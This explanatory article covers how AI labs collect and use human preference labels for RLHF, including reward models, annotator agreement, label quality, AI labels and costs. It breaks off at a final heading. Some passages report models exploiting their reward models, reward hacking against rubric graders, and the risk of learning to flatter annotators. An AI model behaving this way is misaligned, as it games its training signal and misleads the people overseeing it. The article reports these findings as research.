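# Human preference data at frontier AI labs: its quality, its cost, and how it compares with AI labels

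## What is human preference data, and how do AI labs use it?

Human preference data is a record of people's choices between answers from an AI system. An annotator reads a prompt (whatever a user typed) and two answers to it, then marks the better one, and that mark is called a preference label. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and other developers of large language models use these labels to train the models behind their chat products. They collect the labels in bulk, often through data vendors, which are companies that recruit and manage annotators.

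The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Labs first use the labels to train a reward model, which scores any answer to a prompt, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. They learn the scoring from human labels because nobody can write a formula for a good answer. A program can check whether 17 × 23 is 391, but no program can settle whether a letter of condolence is kind. Most people can quickly tell which of two letters is kinder.

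RLHF leans heavily on that difference. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on the subject, argues that people and models alike find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. So an annotator can usefully label answers better than any she could produce, and a model can end up writing better than the people who trained it. OpenAI saw this early. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, and annotators preferred its summaries to the posters' own about 65% of the time, even after a correction for length. (Redditors summing up their own posts are not a high bar, admittedly.)

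### One prompt through the pipeline

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reprints the instructions that Anthropic gave its annotators. In one example, a user who has a cat and has just got a dog asks how to introduce them. One sample answer recommends a slow, controlled introduction, a safe space for each animal, and a vet if things go badly. Another claims that 70% of homes with several pets have this problem and that feeding the animals right next to each other always works. In the instructions, Anthropic praises the first answer as correct and suitably humble, and criticises the second as wrong, overconfident and supported by an invented statistic.

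Anthropic's annotators saw such pairs in a chat window. They wrote a message, received two replies, and clicked a button on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". The chosen reply became part of the conversation, and the annotator wrote the next message. In a separate "red-teaming" task, annotators tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply.

The row had eight positions and no middle, so an annotator could not declare a tie. If two replies seemed equally good, the instructions told her to click near the centre. Very little of this grading survived into training. Bai and colleagues threw out every comparison with the weakest available preference and treated the rest as plain wins of equal weight:

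| Position on the scale | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator's view | A far better | A better | A better | A barely better | B barely better | B better | B better | B far better |
| Label in training | A | A | A | none | none | B | B | B |

Most labs still reduce the grade to a binary choice, though they collect it in different ways. Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) gave annotators three strengths (slightly better, better, much better) and reserved "slightly" for small differences and matters of personal taste. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI sped up collection by having annotators rank between four and nine answers at once. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Those pairs overlap a great deal, and when OpenAI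 shuffled them together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data. The team therefore kept all the pairs from each prompt together.

Newer interfaces are designed to help annotators read the answers. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes one in which a language model breaks each answer into factual claims, fades those less relevant to the prompt and links corresponding claims. The annotator still gives a binary preference.

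### From choices to scores

The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer, one that outputs a single number instead of the next word. To train it, labs need a rule connecting scores to choices, and nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A. If the reward model gives the slow-introduction answer 2.0 and the feeding answer 0.5, the difference is 1.5. Sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that an annotator will choose the slow introduction 82% of the time. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. If she picks the slow introduction, the penalty is about 0.20. If she picks the feeding advice, it is about 1.70, and the training step pushes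 the two scores closer together. Training on many thousands of pairs moves the scores toward the values that best predict annotators' choices.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding ten to both leaves the prediction at 82%, so a score of 2.0 means nothing on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, therefore warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute measure of value. The predicted probabilities can still be quite accurate. Bai and colleagues checked them on pairs the reward model had not trained on, and for helpfulness the predictions matched the annotators' choices very well.

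*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions about people's preferences: anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, a single number can capture the preferences, only the difference between scores matters, and it doesn't matter which annotator gave the label. Real annotators often violate these assumptions. If half of them like short answers and half like thorough ones, the reward model has to combine both preferences into one score.

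### Training against the score

Now the language model gets a fresh batch of prompts, with no labels attached. It writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left alone, this process would drift towards whatever odd text happens to score well. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty:

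R = r(answer) − β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model)

If training has made an answer twenty times more likely than it was at the start, the logarithm is about 3. With β at 0.1 (a made-up value), the answer's score drops by 0.3. Stiennon and colleagues explain that this penalty keeps the model's answers close to the kind of text the reward model learned from.

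Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested how far a reward model's scores can be trusted. They split their preference labels in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained language models against one reward model while using the other only to check the results. The two reward models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the one held back, so part of the apparent improvement came from exploiting one reward model's quirks.

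Within those limits, the method worked well enough to change the industry. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues found that annotators preferred outputs from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those from plain GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

Labs then repeat the process, because a trained model writes differently from the model whose answers the annotators labelled. They want on-policy data, meaning preference labels on answers written by the model in training or a closely related one. ("Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model being trained.) Anthropic gave its annotators new models roughly every week for about five weeks. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger effort at Meta, which built 15 generations of a social chat model, tested the first seven internally and released the other eight to the public. Meta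 sampled conversations with the current version, had annotators compare replies, and trained the next version on the results. Lambert thinks on-policy labels improve training but concedes that the need for them "is not well documented".

### Agreement, noise and bias

Preference labels can't be checked against a correct answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them as judgments that people make under instructions and time pressure, with their own cultural background, and notes that two reasonable annotators may disagree. The usual check is the agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two annotators (or an annotator and a model) choose the same answer. With two options, random guessing gives 50% agreement. In 2022, OpenAI's annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

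Labelling errors can be random (noise) or lean consistently in one direction (bias). Noise, such as when a tired annotator misreads a sentence or clicks the wrong button, averages out over many labels. If annotators are right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three is right about 78% of the time and a majority vote of eleven about 92%. Collecting more labels doesn't remove bias. For example, Anthropic's instructions warned annotators that the model made up web addresses and told them to treat any link with great suspicion, but they often preferred replies with dead links anyway. A reward model trained on those choices can learn to favour links, and more labels from the same people would reinforce that preference.

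Bias can also raise the agreement rate, since annotators who share a weakness for links will agree about them.

### When a model does the annotator's job

An AI labeller is a language model that provides preference labels for training. RLHF with these labels is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and the rest of the pipeline stays the same.

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) shows the basic method for getting preference labels from a language model. The researchers turned the comparison task they had been giving annotators into a multiple-choice question with options (A) and (B), and recorded the probability the model assigned to each letter. They then scaled the two probabilities to sum to 1, so 0.6 on (A) and 0.2 on (B) would become a label of 75% for A and 25% for B. This keeps some of the uncertainty that a binary label discards. Anthropic used these labels only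 for harmlessness and kept human labels for helpfulness.

Other teams write the prompt as a job description. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes one that tells a model it is "an expert at judging the quality of online internet content", gives it a Reddit question with two answers, and asks it to output 1 or 2 for the answer readers would upvote. The paper's prompt for spotting harmful replies uses the words "The most important part of the task is choosing", which also appear in Anthropic's 2022 instructions to human annotators, so the model gets more or less the same instructions as a person doing the job.

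Models also have biases when they judge answers, such as favouring whichever comes first. To account for this, *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024) ran every comparison twice with the order swapped, and recorded a tie if the model preferred a different answer the second time.

An LLM judge can get almost the same prompt as an AI labeller, but it scores or compares finished models' answers in an evaluation, and its verdicts aren't used for training. A model trained on one labeller's preferences will tend to score well when that labeller is also the judge, even where those preferences are bad. If an experiment uses the same model in both roles, the judge's scores are therefore not an independent test of the trained model.

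### Preference labels among the training signals of 2026

Labs no longer rely only on preference labels. For mathematics and programming, they can compute rewards automatically, using a program that compares the final answer with the known one or runs the code against tests. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that such rewards require a verifiable truth to check against. There often isn't one for a medical explanation or a research report, so labs increasingly use rubrics, which are written lists of criteria, often produced by experts. A language model grades each answer against the rubric. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) finds rubrics useful even where a correct answer exists, because a right-or-wrong reward doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning.

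A lab can use all of these together. The technical report *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes rule-based checkers for logic and code, a reward model trained on preference pairs for tasks that can't be checked automatically, and a rubric-based grader for research reports.

Overall preference judgments are still useful alongside rubrics because they can catch some of what a rubric leaves out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) provide decent evidence of this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models against a rubric grader and then evaluated them with three separate LLM judges. When the training grader was weak, much of the gain disappeared once stronger graders applied the same rubric. Even strong graders sometimes favoured answers that judges without a rubric rated worse overall. Those answers covered more of the rubric's points but were less accurate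 and less concise.

Human choices also remain central when the product is conversation. In Meta's social chat pipeline, Nie and colleagues used labels from trained annotators as the primary reward signal. They also had millions of real users to learn from, but found signals such as emoji reactions too noisy for that role.

"Preference data" does not always come from people. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) says that language models often produce it. Their labels can be much cheaper. *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* reports spending $100 on about 50,000 comparisons from GPT-3.5 and $720 on human labels for 2,000. According to Lambert, it is unknown how frontier labs divide their own budgets between people and models. Researchers outside the labs have had to use whatever human labels they could find. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), for example, used an AI labeller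 on a preference dataset that OpenAI had already released. It is disputed whether cheap AI labels also match the human labels that labs buy and keep private.

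## What makes one set of human labels better than another?

Much of the public evidence on label quality comes from comparing two OpenAI projects that collected human labels for text summarisation, one in 2019 and one in 2020. A model trained on the first set of labels learned to copy sentences out of the text, while a model trained on the second learned to write proper summaries. Most of the remaining evidence comes from what OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta published about their chat models in 2022 and 2023.

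Researchers have no correct answers to check labels against, so they judge a set of labels by how often annotators agree with the people who designed the task, and by how good the trained model turns out to be. Neither test is enough alone. OpenAI's 2019 model, for example, did extremely well in its annotators' own votes, but those votes don't establish that the labels were good.

### The annotators who rewarded copying

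In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. They bought the labels from Scale AI, a data vendor. For each label, an annotator picked the best of four summaries of a text. The largest training runs used 60,000 labels.

Annotators preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% of the time on news. But they preferred the first three sentences of the text, copied word for word, to the human-written summaries even more often, 97% of the time on Reddit and 89% on news. The model had learned a similar method, copying whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news, but skipping greetings and other preamble.

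OpenAI's instructions partly excuse the annotators. They were asked to favor summaries that were useful, accurate and made sense on their own, and to mark down anything that didn't appear in the text. The instructions didn't mention copying, and copied sentences are nearly always accurate. When the researchers checked 30 of each model's summaries per dataset, they found that 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate. For a model trained on human-written summaries, the counts were 8 for Reddit and 19 for news.

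Ziegler and colleagues also suspected that annotators might be saving time by looking for copied sentences. An annotator can spot a copy in seconds, but checking a paraphrase means reading the post. This shortcut would bias the labels, so collecting more from the same people wouldn't have fixed the problem.

The researchers measured the mismatch only afterwards. With four options, random guessing gives 25% agreement. Two of the researchers picked the same answer about 60% of the time, while a researcher and an annotator did so somewhere between 38% and 46% of the time. (The main text and the appendix of the paper assign the exact figures differently, but all of them fall in that range.)

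To check quality, Scale AI mixed test questions into the real work, using ones on which several trusted annotators had already agreed, and dropped freelancers who did badly on them. But the test questions used text from the original model. As training went on, the new model's text looked less and less like the original's, so annotators could in principle tell a test from a real question. OpenAI was also feeding labels into training almost as they arrived, so by the time Scale AI identified a poor annotator, the reward model might already have learned from that annotator's labels.

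### What OpenAI changed

For the 2020 project, Stiennon and colleagues stopped collecting labels during training. Instead, they sent annotators comparisons in large batches, which left time to check the work, and retrained the models on everything collected so far before sending the next batch.

The researchers also compared many summaries themselves, hired a few annotators to do the same, and argued over the disagreements before writing instructions for a larger group. New annotators then went through paid training. After some of the practice comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Annotators who were too slow or disagreed with the researchers too often didn't get further work.

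After that, the researchers kept checking the annotators' work by drawing 10% to 20% of each annotator's questions from a pool that other annotators also answered. This let them find disagreements and discuss them with the annotators involved. They also ran a shared chat room, held office hours and sometimes talked through hard cases on video calls.

The 2019 project shows what can happen without a chat room. A coding bug made the model produce whatever annotators rated lowest. OpenAI had told them to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep, and the annotators had no way to stop the run. Ziegler and colleagues proposed something like the cord that lets any worker on a Toyota assembly line halt production.

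The comparison task also changed. Before seeing the Reddit post, annotators read each summary and wrote down what they took it to mean. This exposes summaries that seem clear only to someone who already knows the post, and presumably makes it harder to pick a copied sentence on reflex.

After all this, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, give or take 2 points, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, give or take 4. The gap is within the error of those two estimates, so the figures suggest that an annotator's label was about as good as a researcher's. They cover only the pairs that researchers had labelled most heavily, which were summaries from one small model. Over the whole training set, Stiennon and colleagues put agreement between annotators and researchers at about 73%.

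These rates aren't comparable to the 38% to 46% from 2019, when annotators chose among four summaries instead of two. The way the two groups of annotators treated copying is more telling. In 2019, they preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the poster's own summary 97% of the time. In 2020, simple copying did poorly with annotators on Reddit posts. OpenAI had also filtered the posts and removed the shortest and longest human summaries, but it's hard to see how filtering alone could reverse such a strong preference.

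On news articles, the annotators still preferred copied text. They gave an article's first three sentences an average of 6.23 out of 7, and the human-written summaries 5.54. This time the researchers examined a sample of 143 judgments and found 20 in which the copied sentences had won by three points or more. In 13 of those 20, the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it included facts that weren't in the article. (The summaries were highlights from news sites, probably meant for readers who had already seen the headline.) The researchers concluded that the annotators were right. The 2019 annotators' preference for copying may also have been partly sound judgment, at least on news.

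OpenAI changed the schedule, the training, the instructions and the task at roughly the same time, so we can't tell from the 2020 result which mattered most. Evidence on each one has to come from other sources, and it's less complete.

### Asking the right question

The 2019 instructions for Reddit summaries were a few lines long. In 2020 OpenAI listed six qualities in rough order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style, and added worked examples and answers to common questions.

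Some comparisons stayed hard. In one post, a woman whose mother left when she was 14 is dreading a trip to look at wedding dresses with her future mother-in-law. In summary A, she doubts whether to try on dresses at all and whether her bridal party can get things done. In summary B, she expects to cry like a baby and offend her mother-in-law. The researchers considered A inaccurate, since she never says she doubts whether to try on dresses, and B accurate but too narrow. Four annotators chose A and three chose B. More detailed instructions could shift that vote, but someone at the lab would first have to decide how much inaccuracy the product should accept in exchange for a fuller summary.

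One way round the problem is to ask about each quality separately. *Safe RLHF* (2023) compares two ways of labelling the same kind of answers. When crowdworkers gave one overall preference, they agreed with each other 61.65% of the time. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. Researchers also approved more of the separate labels, and training on them produced a more helpful model, which suggests that the higher agreement wasn't only due to easier questions. Helpfulness and safety still have to be traded off, but the researchers do this during training, where they can see and adjust the balance, instead of leaving it to each crowdworker.

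Some questions are bad because they make annotators guess too much. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked annotators whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. They switched to narrower questions, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated a protected class.

OpenAI also changed its annotators' priorities depending on what the labels were for. For training, it asked them to put helpfulness first when a user requested something potentially harmful. For the final evaluation, it asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. An annotator could therefore label the same pair in opposite ways and follow the instructions both times. A set of labels can only be good for a particular purpose, so anyone who reuses one needs to know what its annotators were told to prioritize.

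Who wrote the prompt also matters. Most of the prompts behind OpenAI's 2022 preference labels came from customers, so annotators had to work out what a stranger wanted and skip the prompt if they couldn't tell. Anthropic's annotators wrote their own prompts, so they knew what they wanted. But people may favour answers that agree with them, so having annotators label replies to their own prompts may teach the model to flatter. Lambert, who credits this worry to the researcher John Schulman, lists it among the questions researchers haven't settled.

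### Choosing the annotators

OpenAI and Anthropic recruited labelers differently in 2022. At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork. A screening test measured how well candidates spotted harmful outputs and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different demographic groups.

OpenAI then hired a second group from the same places without giving them the test. Annotators in the screened group agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% in the unscreened group, so the screening evidently didn't improve agreement. It could still have been useful, because OpenAI designed it to find people who notice harm, and annotators who all miss the same harms will still agree with each other. The unscreened annotators also preferred the RLHF-trained models to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened ones.

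In another test, OpenAI split its annotators into five groups and trained reward models on the labels from four groups at a time. The models predicted those annotators' choices 72.4% of the time and the choices of the group left out 69.6% of the time. All the annotators came from the same small pool, so we can't tell from this test how well the models would predict the choices of, for example, doctors or people in another country.

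Anthropic used a much lighter process. Bai and colleagues began with US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, who held the site's "master" qualification. About 20 of them were producing roughly 80% of the data. The researchers chose whom to keep by reading their conversations with the model, not by testing their labels. They favored workers whose dialogues were varied and sophisticated, on the theory that people who write well also judge well. The researchers mostly let annotators decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and hoped that a large, diverse dataset would be as useful as a smaller one with more checking.

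When the researchers later compared their labels with the crowdworkers' on about 320 examples, the two groups agreed only about 63% of the time. Bai and colleagues call this agreement poor, though they also suspected that the sample was unlucky. Yet the largest reward model trained on the crowdworkers' labels agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, as one would expect if many of the crowdworkers' errors were random. So Anthropic's decision to favor volume seems to have worked reasonably well, at least for the errors that averaging can fix.

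Anthropic found that label quality fell considerably when it tried Mechanical Turk's general and international workers, but it based this on spot checks, not a systematic study.

It's tempting to line up the agreement rates from all these projects and rank the teams:

| Project | What people compared | Who agreed with whom | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Four summaries or story continuations | Researchers with annotators | 38% to 46% |
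| Stiennon and colleagues | Two Reddit summaries | Researchers with annotators | 77% on one subset, about 73% overall |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Answers to varied prompts | Annotators with each other | 73% screened, 77% unscreened |
| Bai and colleagues | Two chat replies | Researchers with annotators | About 63% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Two answers, judged overall | Annotators with each other | About 62% |

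Ranking these figures would mean very little, because some measure agreement with researchers and others measure agreement among annotators, who may share the same bad habits. The tasks also differ, and difficulty alone can change the agreement rate a lot. When OpenAI researchers judged summaries in 2020, they agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and about 80% on the easiest. That difference is about as large as the gap between Anthropic's 63% and OpenAI's 77%.

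### Time and pay

If the 2019 annotators rewarded copying because it let them work faster, how a lab pays annotators should affect the quality of their labels. An annotator who is paid a fixed sum per comparison earns less per hour when she reads carefully. Stiennon and colleagues paid by the hour, though they also set a minimum speed.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found it easier to encourage very good conversations on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour. But Mechanical Turk workers, whom they paid by the task, produced data much faster and supplied about 80% of it. When Anthropic introduced a slower system that generated several replies and showed only the best, workers paid by the task earned less for their time. They reported this in the project's Slack channel, and Anthropic raised the rate.

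This evidence fits the common-sense view that rushed people make worse judgments. It's only suggestive, because neither company reports giving the same comparisons to similar people under both kinds of pay.

### Should a lab label each pair more than once?

With a fixed budget, a lab can label many pairs once or fewer pairs several times. Extra labels on the same pair help. In OpenAI's 2020 data, a single annotator agreed with the researchers 72% of the time on pairs that several people had labelled, and the majority choice of three annotators agreed with them 77% of the time.

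Stiennon and colleagues usually bought just one label per pair. They found that doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 points. On that trend, labelling each pair three times, and so covering a third as many pairs, would lower accuracy by about 1.7 points, before counting any gain from cleaner labels. That gain is harder to estimate. One label per pair is at least defensible when the errors are mostly noise, because the reward model averages over many labels.

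Discussing comparisons works better than voting on them. When OpenAI's researchers discussed comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%, though some of that increase may have come from politeness or from one person wearing down another. Discussing every pair would take far too much time, so discussion makes more sense for training annotators and writing instructions, which is roughly how OpenAI used it.

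Shared questions also help researchers notice when standards shift. Annotators may slowly change what they reward as they gain experience or as the model improves. In an early version of their project, Ziegler and colleagues asked for scores from 1 to 10, and the scores drifted as people got used to the model's newer outputs. In 2020, OpenAI checked for drift by including the same comparison, between an older model's summaries and human-written ones, in most batches, and the win rate stayed roughly constant.

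Throwing out bad labels mostly made OpenAI's results worse. Annotators had marked how confident they were in each choice. Their low-confidence labels improved the reward model less than their confident ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Excluding the annotators who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either. Labels that are right 60% of the time still carry some information, so deleting them loses information along with the errors.

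This result may depend on OpenAI's earlier screening. The company had already turned away people who failed the paid training and had fired its worst performers, so there may have been few bad labels left to remove. A lab that collects labels from an unscreened crowd may still need to filter them. But the result raises the possibility that Anthropic loses some useful labels by discarding every comparison in the weakest category of preference.

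### Labels that fit the model

Even careful labels may not help if they cover a different kind of text from what the reward model will score. In an example from Bai and colleagues, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In one answer, the assistant admits that it doesn't know and suggests a Google search. In the other, it claims to have done the search and gives a fluent explanation with mistakes, including a total of 270 electors. (There are 538, and a candidate needs 270 to win.) Anthropic's reward models scored the second answer much higher. Bai and colleagues think this may be because Anthropic's researchers wrote both answers, while the reward models had learned only from text written by models.

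The same thing can happen during ordinary RLHF, as training makes the model's answers less like the ones annotators labelled. The reward model still scores the new answers, but less of its training data is relevant to them, which is why labs want on-policy data.

Ziegler and colleagues tested how much this matters by training two summarisers on 60,000 labels each, one with labels on the starting model's text only and the other with labels on text from the model as it changed. Annotators preferred the second summariser about two times in three. On simpler tasks, such as continuing a story in a cheerful or vivid way, fresh labels made no difference, and 5,000 labels were enough. So the value of on-policy data seems to depend on how much training has to change the model. The evidence is less reliable than it looks, though. The researchers warn that results varied a lot between training runs,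 and the annotators who judged the summaries were the same ones who tended to favour copied text.

Anthropic's evidence supports the same conclusion and has a similar weakness. When Bai and colleagues updated the models every week and had annotators label the new replies, crowdworkers rated the resulting models higher, and the dataset gained more examples of very good replies. But as they point out, the annotators had probably been getting better over the same weeks.

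Freshness also made quality control harder, which was one of the two things that went wrong in 2019. Collecting labels in batches is a compromise between freshness and quality control, and Meta did this on a far larger scale than OpenAI had. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat model of that name, describes 14 weekly batches with more than a million comparisons in total. Later batches were generally bigger, because Meta kept adding annotators and the existing ones became quicker. Meta also took the answers being compared from successively better versions of the model.

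Those better models made the annotators' job harder. The share of pairs they marked "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply from batch to batch, while the share of clear wins fell. Anthropic's reward models were also less accurate when both replies in a pair were good. A lab that improves its models through RLHF therefore has to keep buying labels that are harder to give than the previous ones.

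Meta got more out of each label by using the strength of the preference as well as its direction. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how companies collect and use such data, reports that Meta had annotators choose among four strengths and added a margin to the reward model's training penalty, with larger margins for stronger preferences. In effect, the margin is subtracted from the difference between the two answers' scores before the penalty is calculated. For example, the two answers about introducing a dog to a cat have scores of 2.0 and 0.5, a difference of 1.5, so the usual penalty is about 0.20. With a margin of 1 (a made-up value), the difference falls to 0.5 and the penalty rises to about 0.47. The larger penalty trains the reward model to push the two scores further apart.

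According to the survey *Decoding Alignment*, Meta also used public datasets to start training its reward models while its own labels were still coming in. These included labels released by Anthropic and OpenAI, a Stanford dataset and material from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and Meta used them alongside its own data. Meta evidently thought public labels were worth having, but it also thought it needed a million of its own. The survey found no comparable account in Meta's follow-up work.

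Labels can also be a poor fit when annotators see the right model but choose the worse reply. In Anthropic's red-teaming task, annotators picked the more harmful reply, which suited researchers who wanted to study bad behaviour. But the conversations kept getting worse, and Bai and colleagues came to think this made it difficult to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They advise other teams to have annotators choose the better reply even when the subject is harm.

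If labels have to fit the model, a reward model that somebody else trained should be risky to use, even if it scores well on benchmarks, and there's decent evidence that it is. RewardBench, a benchmark that Lambert helped create, tests whether a reward model picks the better answer in a fixed set of pairs. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse models when used for training. That paper also introduces a competing benchmark, so its claim deserves a little caution.

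But *RewardBench 2* (2025), which presents a successor to the original, reaches the compatible conclusion that high accuracy is necessary for good RLHF but doesn't guarantee it, because results also depend on the training setup. A high-scoring reward model can be used as is to pick the best of several answers. For reinforcement learning, the paper advises copying the recipe behind the best reward model and training a new one within one's own process. Lambert cites this work as evidence that on-policy labels are especially important, and that they beat popular datasets built from a mixture of other models' answers.

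### Can a lab simply pay for quality?

A rich company could in principle hand all these problems to a data vendor. But Lambert, in one of the few public accounts of working with vendors, reports that they have a limited supply of good annotators and tend to favour big customers and famous names. Customers have to book weeks ahead for subjects in high demand, such as mathematics and programming.

A small contract might run for six weeks, with a delivery each week. The first deliveries are mostly for working out what the customer wants, and the customer should expect to throw away a larger share of them than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the labels should be visibly improving the model.

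Labeling contracts sometimes fail, and Lambert blames both vendors and customers. He says vendors repeatedly delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action, though he doesn't name them or say how often this happened. A customer that is new to RLHF may not be able to turn the first labels into a better model quickly enough to tell the vendor what to change. Meanwhile, the contract continues, and annotators keep comparing answers from a model the customer doesn't trust. He thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on labels that never contributed to a finished model.

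OpenAI's two summarisation projects are a rough test of how far spending alone can improve labels, because Scale AI supplied annotators for both. In 2019, OpenAI sent Scale AI short instructions and about 100 worked examples and left quality control largely to the vendor. Scale AI put significant effort into adapting its checks to the fast-moving project, but OpenAI still often discovered drops in quality only after a training run had finished. In 2020, OpenAI hired annotators through Scale AI again, and also through Upwork and another labelling company, Lionbridge. This time OpenAI's researchers trained the annotators, answered their questions and checked their work, and the labels were much better. Stiennon and colleagues report that this took thousands of hours of annotators' time and a significant amount of researchers' time.

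## What does a lab's preference pipeline cost?

Frontier labs don't publish what they spend on preference labels, so outsiders must infer the cost from a few price estimates, advertised pay rates and data vendors' revenues. The price of a label covers the annotator's pay and the vendor's margin. The lab also pays for writing instructions, early batches it throws away, running the model that annotators talk to, and its own researchers' time.

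### What an annotator's time costs

Pay depends mostly on expertise. AI trainers earn $31 an hour on average, and simple tasks pay $12 to $25, according to *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, an article in the Swedish publication Dagens PS. Mercor, a data vendor that recruits professionals, compiled those figures from job sites. Mercor advertises $110 to $250 an hour for doctors and $60 to $150 for lawyers, and says its overall average is $111.

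The customer pays more than annotators receive, because the vendor takes a cut. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to a Chinese summary of reporting on the company's finances (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*). So a customer pays roughly $1.50 for every dollar that reaches an annotator. A smaller rival, micro1, seems to keep a similar share. Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, reports that micro1's annualised revenue is $500 million before it pays contractors and $150 million to $200 million after.

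That's enough for a rough formula:

price of a label = hourly pay × (minutes per label / 60) × 1.5

| Annotator | Hourly pay | Price of a 3-minute label | Price of a 20-minute label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average AI trainer | $31 | $2.33 | $15.50 |
| Average Mercor expert | $111 | $8.33 | $55.50 |
| Doctor at the top advertised rate | $250 | $18.75 | $125.00 |

The task times are invented, and the 1.5 may not hold for other vendors. But the results for short tasks fit Lambert's estimate, in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, that a human preference label costs $1 to $10 or more. The "or more" matters for expert work, since a doctor's 20-minute comparison of two treatment plans costs over $100 in the table.

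Advertised rates may overstate what people earn. Dagens PS reports that one company promised Swedish speakers at least €26 an hour, but workers on LinkedIn said they got as little as €3. bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a contractor on a project for a leading AI lab. The client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and she and her colleagues weren't paid for tasks that ran over. These are individual complaints, so we can't tell from them how common the practice is.

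### What the lab pays before the first label arrives

Some costs hardly change with the number of labels. Somebody has to write the instructions, build the interface, recruit or vet the annotators, and prepare the training code. Lambert warns that the training setup, evaluation tools and plan for using the data must be ready when collection starts, or the labels become outdated while engineers get the pipeline working.

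The lab also has to run a model to write the answers that annotators compare. Generating a pair of answers probably costs a few cents at most, given Lambert's estimate that an AI labeller can read and judge a pair for under a cent. But the servers have to be available whenever annotators are working, and engineers have to install each new version of the model. Those costs depend more on the length of the project than on the number of labels.

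Researchers' time is harder to price. In an invented example, four people at a lab spend half their time on a six-week project, and each costs the company $500,000 a year. Their time on the project costs about $115,000. Instructions, software and servers might bring the fixed cost to $200,000.

The average cost of a usable label is then:

(F + p × N) / ((1 − d) × N)

Here F is the fixed cost, p is the price of a label, N is the number of labels the lab buys, and d is the share it throws away. With F at $200,000, p at $5 and d at one-fifth, all of them illustrative, the formula gives:

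| Labels bought | Usable labels | Total cost | Cost per usable label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8,000 | $250,000 | $31.25 |
| 100,000 | 80,000 | $700,000 | $8.75 |
| 1,000,000 | 800,000 | $5,200,000 | $6.50 |

Each additional usable label costs $6.25 in every row, because the lab has to buy 1.25 labels to keep one. But the smallest buyer pays nearly five times as much per usable label as the largest, since it spreads the fixed cost over fewer labels. The real gap could be wider, because small buyers are often new, and new buyers will probably discard a larger share of their labels while they work out what to ask for.

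Some of the fixed costs also recur. Labs want on-policy data, so for each new round of training they have to deploy another version of the model and check whether the old instructions still make sense. Meta did this for 14 batches of labels for Llama 2.

### Half a million dollars over six weeks

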